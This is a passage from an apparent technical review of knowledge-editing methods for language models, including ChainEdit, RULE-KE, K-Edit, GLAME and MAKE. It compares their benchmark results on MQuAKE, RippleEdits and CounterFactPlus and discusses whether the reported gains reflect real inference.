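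A student that has stored several new facts may also fail to combine them unless it writes out the steps. Gao and colleagues built FictBio, a dataset of realistic edits in which invented people take over real posts, such as the leadership of a company. After distillation on multi-hop questions with final answers only, the student got 93.8% of the questions right when it answered directly. On those that needed two or three new facts, it scored 71.9% when it answered directly and 99.0% when it reasoned step by step.

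With implausible edits, reasoning instead brought back the old facts. The student trained on final answers fell from 89.0% to 43.6% on MQuAKE when it reasoned before answering. In one case it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it "fictional" and answered from its old knowledge. Llama 3.1-70B, which writes shorter reasoning, fell only from 84.8% to 78.3%.

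The teacher's reasoning can cause the same problem. When Gao and colleagues gave it a bare fact instead of a story, some of its answers included remarks that the fact conflicted with reality but "I have to go with it". A student trained on such text learns to treat the edit as a premise for one question. All the scores the team compared were higher when the teacher's prompt contained a story.

Training on the teacher's reasoning raised the step-by-step score on MQuAKE from 43.6% to 83.0%, but on FictBio it lowered the score for questions with several new facts from 99.0% to 58.3%. The student had copied steps from the teacher's reasoning that were irrelevant to the new question. Which kind of training answer works better therefore depends on how strongly an edit conflicts with what the model has stored, and whoever makes the edit would have to judge that conflict before training.

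## Deriving extra edits from logical rules and knowledge graphs

Distillation passes on only the consequences that the teacher infers and that the training text covers. An alternative is to work out each consequence beforehand and write it into the weights as a derived edit. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with ForwChain, using rules that crowd workers had rated. Later methods use knowledge graphs such as Wikidata, which store facts as triples, to cover more relations than people could check by hand.

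*Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) introduced RULE-KE, which mines rules from a knowledge graph and adds the resulting facts to any editor's list of edits. K-Edit (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) takes facts about the edit's new object straight from the graph, without using rules. Dong and colleagues returned to mined rules in ChainEdit, but had a language model judge them before use.

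### From one edit to two

In Dong and colleagues' example of the procedure, a model stores that Alice's mother is Rose and that Carol's spouse is Mary. The requested edit makes Carol the father of Alice.

1. Match the edit to a rule. The edit changes a "father" fact, and one of the rules is that a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father.
2. Look up the missing entity. Under the rule, Alice's mother should now be Carol's spouse. The program prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
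3. Form the derived edit, (Alice, mother, Rose → Mary).
4. Write both edits into the weights together, using an ordinary editor such as MEMIT.

Without the derived edit, the model would go on naming Rose as Alice's mother.

ChainEdit stores each rule as one or more pairs. Each pair consists of the relation that triggers the rule and a template for the new fact, in which S and O stand for the subject and object of the edit. The rule about mothers gives two pairs:

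$$\langle \text{father},\ (S,\ \text{mother},\ O.\text{spouse})\rangle$$

$$\langle \text{spouse},\ (X,\ \text{mother},\ O)\rangle,\quad\text{where } X \text{ is the entity whose father is } S$$

The upper pair handles Alice's case. The lower pair handles an edit to a father's marriage, where the rule can give the wrong result. If Carol later remarries, ChainEdit changes Alice's mother to Carol's new wife, whom most people would call Alice's stepmother.

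Even a rule without exceptions may not determine which fact should change. Suppose an edit makes Carol Alice's sibling, and the rule is that siblings have the same father. Either Alice's father changes to Carol's or Carol's father changes to Alice's, depending on which family adopted which child. This is the same ambiguity as with Lena and her compatriot Rui. ChainEdit's templates can record both updates:

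$$(\text{Alice},\ \text{father},\ \text{Carol.father})\qquad(\text{Carol},\ \text{father},\ \text{Alice.father})$$

Dong and colleagues leave the choice between the two edits to the user or to another program. An automatic system couldn't avoid the choice by making both edits, because Alice and Carol would then swap fathers and still not share one.

The rule about mothers has the same problem, though it is less obvious. The rule would also hold if Alice's mother were still Rose and Carol's spouse changed from Mary to Rose. The template always changes the mother, but the edit doesn't determine whether the mother or the spouse should change.

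### Where the derived facts come from

To find rules for a relation such as nationality, Dong and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikidata triples with that relation. They then looked for other paths, up to three relations long, that connect the same two entities. Many people are linked to the country of their nationality by a path through their birthplace, which suggests the rule

$$\text{nationality}\leftarrow(\text{born in},\ \text{city of})$$

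The search also included inverse relations, which lead from the object back to the subject. Keeping every pattern above a frequency threshold left 3,120 candidate rules.

Frequency is a poor test of whether a rule is valid, because it counts only the cases where the rule works. A Japanese citizen born in Recife is an exception to the rule about birthplaces but doesn't lower its count. A better measure would be the rule's confidence:

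$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{pairs linked by both the path and the relation}}{\text{pairs linked by the path}}$$

ChainEdit uses a language model to catch the exceptions. The method turns each candidate rule into an if-then sentence, such as "if B is A's father, then B's spouse is A's mother." The model gives its own version of the rule, then grades the candidate as true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. Dong and colleagues kept the rules in the top two grades, about 180 in all. For their main experiments, they narrowed these further by hand, mainly to save computation.

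Facts derived from "usually true" rules are probable consequences rather than entailed facts. For example, the rule that a place lies on the same continent as its country fails for French Guiana.

RULE-KE gets its rules from AMIE3, the mining program that Moteu Ngoli and colleagues used for their benchmark. AMIE3 gives each rule a score α between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold. The wording of an edit may differ from that of the rule, as when the edit concerns whom Tom "works for" and the rule concerns his "company". RULE-KE therefore turns the relations into vectors with an encoder E and applies a rule only if

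$$\alpha\cdot\max_k\ \cos\big(E(r),\,E(r_k)\big)>\delta$$

where r is the edit's relation and r₁ to rₙ are the relations in the rule's premises. Cheng and colleagues set δ to 0.8, so a rule with α below 0.8 never applies, however well its wording matches. At this setting, the derived facts made the list of edits about 3.9 times as long.

A rule can score highly without being sensible. When Moteu Ngoli and colleagues ran AMIE3 on DBpedia, it found a rule that if two entries share a thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. People can also let bad rules through when they select them by hand. Cheng and colleagues hand-picked 17 representative rules for their own benchmark, and one of them derives a person's native language from the official language of their country of nationality. Under that rule, the edit to Lena's citizenship would make her a native speaker of Japanese.

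K-Edit avoids such mistakes by only chaining facts together. For Lena, it would take the edge (Japan, head of state, emperor) from the graph, combine it with the edit, and write that the head of state of Lena's country is the emperor. This follows from the edit whenever the edge is correct. GLAME also uses the graph's edges, but to compute a single edit rather than to add extra ones.

However, K-Edit covers a narrower range of consequences. In Alice's case, it would add the fact that the spouse of Alice's father is Mary, but it has no rule connecting this with Alice's mother, so Rose would remain her mother.

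### Finding the missing entity

An edit supplies only some of the entities in a rule. RULE-KE's rules are chains of the form

$$r_1(z_0,z_1)\wedge r_2(z_1,z_2)\wedge\dots\wedge r_n(z_{n-1},z_n)\ \rightarrow\ r_h(z_0,z_n)$$

The edit fills in two neighbouring entities in the chain, and the program has to find the ends, z₀ and zₙ. One example is the rule that the owner of the company a person works for is that person's boss. If an edit moves Tom from Amazon to Twitter, the program works forwards to find who owns Twitter and derives that Tom's boss is Elon Musk. If the edit changes Twitter's owner instead, the program works backwards to find who works there.

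Backward questions are much harder because they often have many correct answers. Cheng and colleagues give the example "who holds American nationality?" The model names one person, so the facts about everyone else stay unchanged. In their tests with edit memories, RULE-KE helped less on questions that need the backward step.

K-Edit works only forwards from the new object, so it can help with the question about Lena's head of state but not the one about the citizenship of her firm's founder.

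The methods also differ in where they get the derived fact. ChainEdit queries the language model, so the fact fits with the model's other knowledge but may be false. RULE-KE first checks whether another requested edit supplies the fact, and queries a language model only if none does. K-Edit reads the fact from the knowledge graph, so it can conflict with other edits made at the same time. In an example from Markowitz and colleagues, one edit makes Bill Gates the owner of the LA Lakers, so K-Edit adds an edit that the team's owner was born in Seattle. If another edit has changed Gates's birthplace to New York, the derived edit is wrong.

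They expect such conflicts to be rare outside benchmarks, since a real graph changes along with the world. But many MQuAKE questions depend on several invented edits. With K-Edit, GPT-J correctly answered 22.4% of the questions with one edited fact and 13.9% of those with two. Conflicts may explain part of the difference, though each additional edited fact also gives any editor another chance to fail.

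### How to word and order the derived edits

A derived fact can also fail because the editor stores it in the wrong place. Suppose the requested edit changes Britain's prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and the consequence of interest is the name of the prime minister's spouse. Writing "Rishi Sunak's spouse is Akshata Murty" wouldn't help, because the model already stores this fact. K-Edit instead asks MEMIT to make the model complete this sentence with "Akshata Murty":

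> The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is

Markowitz and colleagues treat the whole phrase "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" as the subject, so MEMIT computes its key at the subject's last token, "Minister", instead of at "Kingdom". They chose this because earlier research had found that a model gathers information about a subject at its last token. They wanted the model to use information about the new prime minister to complete the sentence, rather than memorise a separate fact about the United Kingdom.

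For the same reason, K-Edit writes the requested edit before the derived ones. If the model still associates the phrase with Johnson, the derived edit might change Johnson's spouse instead. On GPT-J, writing the edits in this order gave 14.5% multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE, compared with 12.6% when MEMIT computed all the changes at once. With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracies were 17.0% and 12.7%.

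K-Edit builds the sentences from two templates for each relation, a sentence to complete ("The spouse of ... is") and a noun phrase ("the Prime Minister of ..."). It can nest noun phrases to make chains of any length. With 50 relations, this takes 100 templates, compared with up to 2,500 if every pair of relations needed its own.

ChainEdit writes the derived edits in the same batch as the original edit. These edits often share a subject, which makes MEMIT less reliable.

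### Measured gains

| Method | Model, edited with MEMIT | Test | MEMIT alone | With derived edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE-KE | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | RKE-EVAL | 15.1% | 29.1% |
| RULE-KE | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | MQuAKE | 14.3% | 18.7% |
| K-Edit | GPT-J | MQuAKE | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| K-Edit | Falcon-7B | MQuAKE | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| ChainEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logical generalization | 18.6% | 58.7% |
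| ChainEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reasoning | 34.3% | 37.4% |

Cheng and colleagues built the RKE-EVAL benchmark from their 17 rules. It has 2,947 questions that use one relation in place of two, so a question about Tom's mother might depend on an edit that changes who his father is. The RULE-KE and K-Edit scores come from runs that applied the edits for only one question at a time.

RULE-KE also raised ROME's score on RKE-EVAL from 11.4% to 22.0%, and fine-tuning's from 3.6% to 11.8%. But it barely helped an editor that had already failed. When Cheng and colleagues applied all the benchmark's edits at once, MEMIT scored 0.5% alone and 1.0% with RULE-KE.

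Derived facts may be more useful in an external memory than in the weights. MeLLo keeps edits in such a memory, and its score on RKE-EVAL rose from 18.2% to 41.2% when Cheng and colleagues added derived facts to the memory. This test used LLaMA-2-7B without chat training, so the comparison with MEMIT is approximate.

K-Edit nearly doubled MEMIT's accuracy on both models, but accuracy remained far below the 43.4% that the unedited GPT-J scored on the original facts. When GPT-J reasoned step by step, K-Edit scored 17.0%, slightly less than ROME, which scored 18.1% without any derived edits.

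ChainEdit's gain on logical generalization is much larger and also appears with other editors. The table gives Dong and colleagues' single-edit scores on RippleEdits. The reasoning score combines the two compositionality criteria.

| Model and editor | Logical generalization, alone | With ChainEdit | Reasoning, alone | With ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 18.6% | 58.7% | 34.3% | 37.4% |
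| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 19.3% | 61.5% | 33.2% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 23.7% | 65.7% | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MEMIT | 22.1% | 55.8% | 24.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MEMIT-Merge | 22.3% | 61.5% | 24.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning | 16.5% | 55.6% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 17.6% | 59.6% | 39.5% | 49.0% |

The table leaves out fine-tuning on Llama because of its doubtful baseline.

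Logical generalization scores rose by 34 to 42 points, while reasoning scores rose by less than 10 and in one case by only 0.4. The difference is probably due to the kinds of facts ChainEdit writes. Its rules produce facts with a single relation, such as the name of Alice's mother, and logical generalization questions ask for such facts. Reasoning questions combine the edit with another fact, as in the example of Lena's head of state, and ChainEdit usually doesn't write a fact that answers them.

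The gains on logical generalization were similar for the 1.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. If the edited model had to infer the consequences itself, the larger one should have an advantage.

### Three adapted datasets

Dong and colleagues also tested ChainEdit on their three variants of RippleEdits, which avoid penalising the model where its stored facts differ from Wikidata's. The filtered variant leaves out questions that need facts the model lacks, the replaced variant takes its expected answers from the model's own facts, and the in-prompt variant includes the intermediate fact in the prompt.

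These are the scores for MEMIT-Merge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Logical generalization, alone | With ChainEdit | Reasoning, alone | With ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 61.5% | 33.2% | 39.5% |
| Filtered | 19.5% | 71.0% | 34.6% | 42.8% |
| Replaced | 19.6% | 65.8% | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| In-prompt | 33.1% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

Filtering barely changed the results for MEMIT-Merge alone, so its low score on logical generalization doesn't come from gaps in the model's knowledge or disagreements with Wikidata. Filtering added nearly ten points with ChainEdit, probably because a derived edit is correct only if the model can look up the missing entity.

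The in-prompt results suggest that the two scores are low for different reasons. Without ChainEdit, supplying the intermediate fact raised the reasoning score from 33.2% to 68.4%, so the edited model could often combine the edit with another fact when the prompt included that fact. The same help raised the logical generalization score only to 33.1%. In that test, the model had everything it needed except the logical rule, and it seldom applied one without being given it.

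The replaced dataset favours ChainEdit because its expected answers come from the knowledge of the same model that ChainEdit edits. ChainEdit prompts that model for the missing entity and writes the answer into its weights. If the model wrongly gives Susan as Carol's spouse, ChainEdit can write that Susan is Alice's mother and be marked correct. This is reasonable for a test of whether the model's answers are consistent, but the 65.8% shouldn't be read as the share of answers that are true.

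### Do the rules just write the tested answers?

The main objection to ChainEdit is that the edited model may achieve its high score without inferring anything. Dong and colleagues mined Wikidata for rules specifically about the relations in RippleEdits, a benchmark whose facts also come from Wikidata. The benchmark's questions on logical generalization come from rules for those relations too. If both sets contain the rule about mothers, ChainEdit writes "Alice's mother is Mary" into the model, and the model is then tested on who Alice's mother is. On such questions, the score measures how reliably the editor stores a fact it was given directly.

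Dong and colleagues would reply that the rules were mined automatically, not copied from the test questions, that they apply to people and places outside the benchmark, and that the same program could mine rules for other relations. In support, they compare three ways of choosing the rules. Their text describes the results as Llama's, but the table is for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its scores for the full method exactly match that model's main results.

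| Editor | No derived edits | Rules chosen by frequency | Rules judged by a language model | Judged by a model, then selected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 22.1% | 54.7% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 22.3% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 16.5% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| LoRA | 17.6% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 59.6% |

The scores are for logical generalization. Dong and colleagues cut the frequency-based rule set to about 180 rules, to match the size of the set judged by a language model. Selecting rules by frequency alone produced most of the gain. Having a language model judge the rules added seven points with MEMIT-Merge but less than two with the other editors, and selecting rules by hand lowered the score with LoRA. These results support the claim that ChainEdit doesn't depend on manual work.

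It doesn't answer the objection, however, because all three rule sets target the benchmark's relations. It also doesn't show that judging the rules is unnecessary. A rule that made Lena's husband Japanese would write a false fact, but logical generalization would miss the error because it covers only facts that the benchmark expects to change. Relation specificity, which could catch some of the damage, also barely differed between the rule sets, but it covers only a few facts about each subject.

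RULE-KE's results fit the objection. Its gain with MEMIT was 14 points on RKE-EVAL, whose questions Cheng and colleagues built from rules they had mined, but only four points on MQuAKE, which wasn't built from those rules. MQuAKE's questions also need more than a single derived fact, so the match between rules and questions may not explain the whole difference.

Markowitz and colleagues tested the objection more directly by removing from K-Edit's derived edits every graph edge that an MQuAKE question would use. If a question asked for the prime minister's spouse, K-Edit could still add the prime minister's birthplace to the model, but not the spouse's name.

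| Multi-hop accuracy | MEMIT | K-Edit without the tested edges | K-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, answered at once | 8.1% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-J, step by step | 12.3% | 14.8% | 17.0% |
| Falcon-7B, answered at once | 5.9% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Falcon-7B, step by step | 12.6% | 16.3% | 18.4% |

About half the gain remained. K-Edit's standard errors are roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the remaining gain is unlikely to be noise. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the additional facts improve how the model represents the original edit and make its other consequences easier to retrieve.

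K-Edit's two-hop edits can answer two-hop questions outright, and removing the tested edges cut GPT-J's gain on these questions from 7.9 points to 1.9 with step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the gain on three- and four-hop questions remained. (MEMIT's scores in this breakdown average 11.0%, not the 12.3% in the table, so these gains may be slightly overstated.) Some of the remaining edits could also have hinted at the answer. For example, someone's birthplace is good evidence of their citizenship. Removing closely related edges too would show how much of the gain depends on such hints.

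Nobody has published the same test for ChainEdit, but *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* offers indirect evidence. Its experiments gave every editor rule-derived facts to write along with each edit. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit then scored 60.5% on logical generalization, and adding ChainEdit raised this only to 62.7%. MEMIT scored 58.3%, close to the 58.7% that Dong and colleagues report for MEMIT with ChainEdit. Without derived facts, AlphaEdit scored 21.0% when Park and colleagues tested it alongside SUIT. An editor therefore seems to need only the derived facts to reach ChainEdit's score.

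That conclusion is uncertain because the 2026 study also reports high scores when the editors write only the requested edit. In a separate run of this kind on GPT-J, the model got 58% of the rule-derived facts right after MEMIT and 67% after AlphaEdit. Those questions differ from the benchmark's, but the scores are so far above the usual 20% that the study's scoring may be more lenient in general.

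The objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to name Alice's mother correctly, whether it inferred the name or stored it. That person needs derived facts that are correct and cover as many of the edit's consequences as possible. The 2026 study checked up to three derived facts for each of 200 edits per dataset. It found that 95.1% were valid on RippleEdits, 92.8% on CounterFact and 90.6% on ZsRE, an older question-answering dataset. At those rates, between one in 20 and one in 11 derived edits would put a false or unwarranted fact into the weights.

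Coverage is the harder problem. Cohen and colleagues warn that RippleEdits contains only a small fraction of the possible ripple effects, and that specialised knowledge bases are often incomplete. A company's database might list staff and their managers but lack the relations a program needs to mine a rule. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ChainEdit can't find rules the graph doesn't support and drops rules that hold only under certain conditions. They also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

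Showing that an edited model infers consequences requires stronger evidence than a high score on facts it was given. The 2026 study suggests holding some derived facts back from the editor and testing the model on those. For ChainEdit, this would mean mining rules for some relations, testing on others, and measuring how much of the 40-point gain remains.

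## Computing the edit from a knowledge-graph neighbourhood

Derived edits add up quickly, because every fact about Japan that might matter to Lena needs its own sentence and its own place in the weights. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such facts without writing any of them into the weights separately. Its editor, GLAME, uses facts from a graph to calculate a single edit, whereas K-Edit, from Markowitz and colleagues, turns them into additional edits. GLAME builds on ROME and changes one matrix once, and the graph affects only the value stored under Lena's key.

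### From a subgraph to one weight change

For the edit (Lena, citizen of, Brazil → Japan), GLAME works as follows.

1. Sample a subgraph. Find Japan in Wikidata and retrieve the facts that lead out from it, such as (Japan, head of state, emperor) and (Japan, capital, Tokyo). Keep at most 20 of them for GPT-2 XL or 40 for GPT-J, preferring relations that are rare in the dataset. Together with the edit, each fact forms a two-step chain that starts at Lena.
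2. Get initial vectors. Run the name of each entity and relation through the unedited model by itself, and take the hidden state at its last token from an early layer (the 5th in GPT-2 XL, the 2nd in GPT-J).
3. Pass these vectors through a relational graph network, which combines them into one vector for Lena.
4. Add that vector to the output of the feed-forward layer at the last token of Lena's name. The sum is a candidate for the target value.
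5. Train the graph network, with the language model's weights fixed, until the candidate makes the model complete "Lena is a citizen of" with "Japan".
6. Solve for the weight change that makes Lena's key return the target.

A graph neural network gives each node of a graph a vector and updates the vectors in rounds, called layers. In each layer, a node's new vector combines its old one with those of its neighbours. In a relational graph network, a neighbour's contribution also depends on the relation that links the two nodes, so Tokyo contributes differently as Japan's capital than it would as someone's birthplace. GLAME updates the vector z of a node v by

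$$z_v^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{(r,u)\in N(v)}W_1^{(t)}\big(z_u^{(t)}+z_r\big)+W_2^{(t)}z_v^{(t)}\Big)$$

where N(v) contains each neighbour u with its relation r, W₁ and W₂ are trainable matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of layers equals the depth of the subgraph, here two.

Two layers are needed because facts about Japan reach Lena only in the second layer, through Japan. A toy version with single numbers in place of vectors shows this. Lena starts at 1, Japan at 2, the emperor at 3 and Tokyo at 1, with every relation at 0 and both matrices equal to 0.5. In the first layer, Japan becomes 0.5 × (3 + 1) + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and Lena becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In the second, Lena becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the emperor had started at 7, Lena would still be at 1.5 after one layer but would end at 3.25.

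Steps 4 and 5 set the target to

$$m_*=m_s+z_s^{(n)}$$

where m_s is the layer's original output for the subject and n the number of graph layers. They then minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_{m_*}\big(o^*\mid x_j,\,p(s,r)\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P_{m_*}(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

The first term rewards the new object after the edit's prompt p(s, r), with N = 50 random openings x_j. The second discourages changes to what the model predicts after p′, a prompt such as "Lena is a". ROME's closed-form solution then gives the new matrix:

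$$\hat W=W+\frac{(m_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here k\* is Lena's key and C is the covariance of keys in a sample of text. Multiplying both sides by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves Ŵk\* = m\*, so the edited matrix maps the key to exactly the planned value. The edited model does not include the graph or the graph network.

### How facts about Japan could reach the answer

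ROME adjusts the target vector until the model outputs "Japan", and many different vectors would produce that output. GLAME has to build its target from the model's own vectors for Japan, Tokyo, the emperor and other related entities. When someone later asks who is head of state in Lena's country of citizenship, the value recalled at Lena's name may already contain some information about these entities, which later layers could use to find the answer.

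The loss does not require this, however, because it rewards only the word "Japan", as ROME's does. The constraint from the graph is also loose. For GPT-J, the network has four trainable 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or about 67 million numbers, while ROME adjusts a single vector of 4,096. A network that large could learn to produce "Japan" and largely ignore the emperor, so experiments are needed to tell whether the neighbouring facts help.

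The sampling rule limits which facts GLAME can use. Japan has far more than 40 facts in Wikidata, so preferring rare relations could exclude common ones such as the head of state. GLAME also follows only relations that lead away from the new object, so, like K-Edit, it can't help with the question about the founder of Lena's firm.

### Results on CounterFactPlus

Zhang and colleagues tested GLAME on CounterFact and on CounterFactPlus, which adds multi-hop questions to 1,031 CounterFact edits. One edit changes Spike Hughes's origins from London to Philadelphia, and the question asks for a famous food associated with the city he comes from, which is now cheesesteaks. The team removed the answers to the multi-hop questions from the subgraphs. In a test on Lena's head of state, the subgraph would therefore omit the emperor, and GLAME would have to use other facts, such as those about Tokyo and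 the yen.

The first three score columns are for GPT-J. On the multi-hop questions, the model had to produce the answer, though some spelling differences were allowed.

| Editor | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Facts about other subjects | Multi-hop, GPT-J | Multi-hop, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% | 15.1% |
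| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 99.3% | 79.0% | 29.7% | 21.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 29.8% | 18.7% |
| ROME, graph facts as extra edits | 68.9% | 67.1% | 78.6% | 13.7% | 5.2% |
| MEMIT, graph facts as extra edits | 53.8% | 40.2% | 82.8% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| GLAME | 100% | 99.3% | 81.4% | 33.0% | 24.0% |

GLAME gained about three percentage points over the best baseline on GPT-J and two and a half on GPT-2 XL. Zhang and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 10.98% and 11.76%. A score of 33% on roughly a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the true gain on either model could be considerably smaller. GLAME also preserved facts about other subjects slightly better than ROME did.

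Writing derived facts as separate edits appears to do serious harm in the two rows with extra edits, but it nearly doubled MEMIT's multi-hop accuracy in K-Edit. The wording of the edits probably explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues' extra edits have the form "Spike Hughes originates from Washington, capital of United States of America", so they all share one subject and hence one key, which is where ROME and MEMIT are least reliable. K-Edit gives each derived fact its own noun phrase as the subject. The comparison therefore shows that GLAME handles a set of graph facts better than Zhang and colleagues' wording does, not that derived edits are harmful in general.

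To find out which part of the method helps, Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph network with simpler ones.

| Version | Multi-hop, GPT-J | Multi-hop, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| No graph module (ROME) | 29.7% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary network that ignores the graph's structure | 30.5% | 21.7% |
| Graph network without relations | 30.2% | 22.6% |
| GLAME | 33.0% | 24.0% |

On GPT-J, nearly all of the gain depended on including the relations. This is consistent with the idea that information about how Tokyo is connected to Japan helps, though differences of a point or two are too small to rank the simpler versions. A stronger control would give GLAME the subgraph of an unrelated country, much as Padmanabhan and colleagues tested random definitions. Without such a control, we can't rule out that part of GLAME's gain comes from training a large network instead of a single vector.

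Larger subgraphs helped only up to a point. Scores peaked at a depth of two on both models and fell at three, where the subgraph would include facts about Tokyo and the emperor. Scores also rose as the number of sampled neighbours increased to 20 for GPT-2 XL and 25 for GPT-J, then fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute both declines to noise from less relevant facts. They list 40 neighbours as their setting for GPT-J, even though they report a peak at 25.

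None of these scores measures whether the edit damages other facts about Lena. CounterFact's questions about unrelated facts concern other subjects. The edit places a value full of associations with Japan at Lena's name in every sentence about her, which could make the model say she was born in Tokyo. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* tested facts of this sort. Among five editors, GLAME had the highest propagation rate (68.23%) and the lowest damage rate (54.46%).

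KGMET, a later editor presented in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Memory Editing with Directional Interventions* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also uses a graph to set the direction of the weight change. It adds orthogonality constraints to keep irrelevant information out of the change. The paper reports improvements of 5–17% on multi-hop tasks.

### What GLAME's MQuAKE score measures

Zhang and colleagues also ran GLAME on 3,000 MQuAKE questions, but with a different measure. They didn't require the model to produce the new answer. They compared the probabilities it gave to the new and old answers, and counted the question as correct if the new one was higher:

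$$\text{efficacy}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1\big[P_{edited}(o^*\mid q)>P_{edited}(o\mid q)\big]\Big]$$

Suppose the edited model is asked who is the head of state of Lena's country, and gives a probability of 2% to Japan's emperor, 1% to Brazil's president and 40% to Japan's prime minister. It would wrongly answer "the prime minister", but the question would count as a success because the emperor is more likely than the president. An edit can also pass by making the old answer less likely without making the new one more likely.

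| Editor | 2 hops, GPT-J | 3 hops, GPT-J | 4 hops, GPT-J | All, GPT-J | All, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 16.8% | 21.3% |
| ROME | 42.8% | 38.4% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| MEMIT | 35.8% | 33.0% | 13.6% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| GLAME | 44.1% | 39.9% | 21.3% | 35.1% | 31.5% |

GLAME's scores are low even on this lenient measure. Choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50%, so a score of 35.1% means the old answer still ranked higher on nearly two-thirds of the questions. GLAME scored about two points higher than ROME on each model.

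The measure also makes editing look far more successful than it is. ROME scored 7.4% when Zhong and colleagues required GPT-J to produce the new answer. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but ROME's 33.2% here clearly doesn't mean the model could answer a third of the questions. For the same reason, K-Edit's and GLAME's MQuAKE scores are not comparable.

GLAME's largest gain on GPT-J was on four-hop questions, where it beat ROME by three points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph gives the model a more solid representation of the new fact. GLAME may instead have mainly weakened the old answers, since a two-step subgraph often stops well short of the end of a four-hop chain. The efficacy score can't distinguish between these explanations.

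GPT-J's answers on CounterFactPlus are better evidence that GLAME can help with inference. Zhang and colleagues edited the model to place the Heritage Range, a group of Antarctic mountains, in Africa, then prompted it for the highest peak on the range's continent. After the GLAME edit, the output was "Kilimanjaro", which the team had kept out of the subgraph. The output was "the Great Plains" after the ROME edit and "Mount McKinley" after the MEND edit.

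### MAKE: associations from the model's own memory

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *MAKE*, object that GLAME has to query an outside graph and build a subgraph for every edit. Their method, Memory-Associated Knowledge Editing, gets the associations from the language model instead. It adds a suffix such as "also known as the" to the new object, here Japan, and uses the model's next-token predictions as a proxy for its associations with that object.

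MAKE uses MEMIT to change the weights but adds two terms to the loss that sets the target. The first, for the new object, is

$$\mathcal L_{AMA}=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{j}D_{KL}\big(D_F[p_j\oplus o^{*+}]\;\|\;D_{F'}[p_j\oplus x^{+}]\big)$$

D_F is the original model's distribution over the next token, and D_F′ is the same distribution with the candidate target in place. The p_j are random openings, o\*⁺ is the new object with the suffix, and x⁺ is the edit's prompt with the same suffix. For Lena, the original model is given "Japan, also known as the", while the altered model is given "Lena is a citizen of" and the suffix, without the word "Japan". To match the original's predictions, the target has to carry Japan's associations. This resembles context distillation, except that it adjusts one hidden vector and compares predictions for a single next token.

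The second term deals with Brazil. It collects tokens that are among the model's top 20 predictions for both the old object and the edit's prompt but not for the new object, then lowers their probability:

$$\mathcal L_{IMI}=\frac1{|P|\,|T|}\sum_{j}\sum_{t\in T}-\log\big(1-P_{F'}(t\mid p_j\oplus x)\big)$$

where T is the set of collected tokens. GLAME has no counterpart to this term, since its subgraph contains only the new object's facts.

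The table gives accuracy on questions that require the edited fact and at least one other fact. zsRE+ adds such questions, written by GPT-4, to ZsRE.

| Model | Test | No edit | ROME | MEMIT | MAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE+ | 14.3% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-J | zsRE+ | 15.8% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE+ | 26.7% | 42.2% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFactPlus | 12.2% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 26.3% |
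| GPT-J | CounterFactPlus | 10.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFactPlus | 17.9% | 46.8% | 44.0% | 52.4% |
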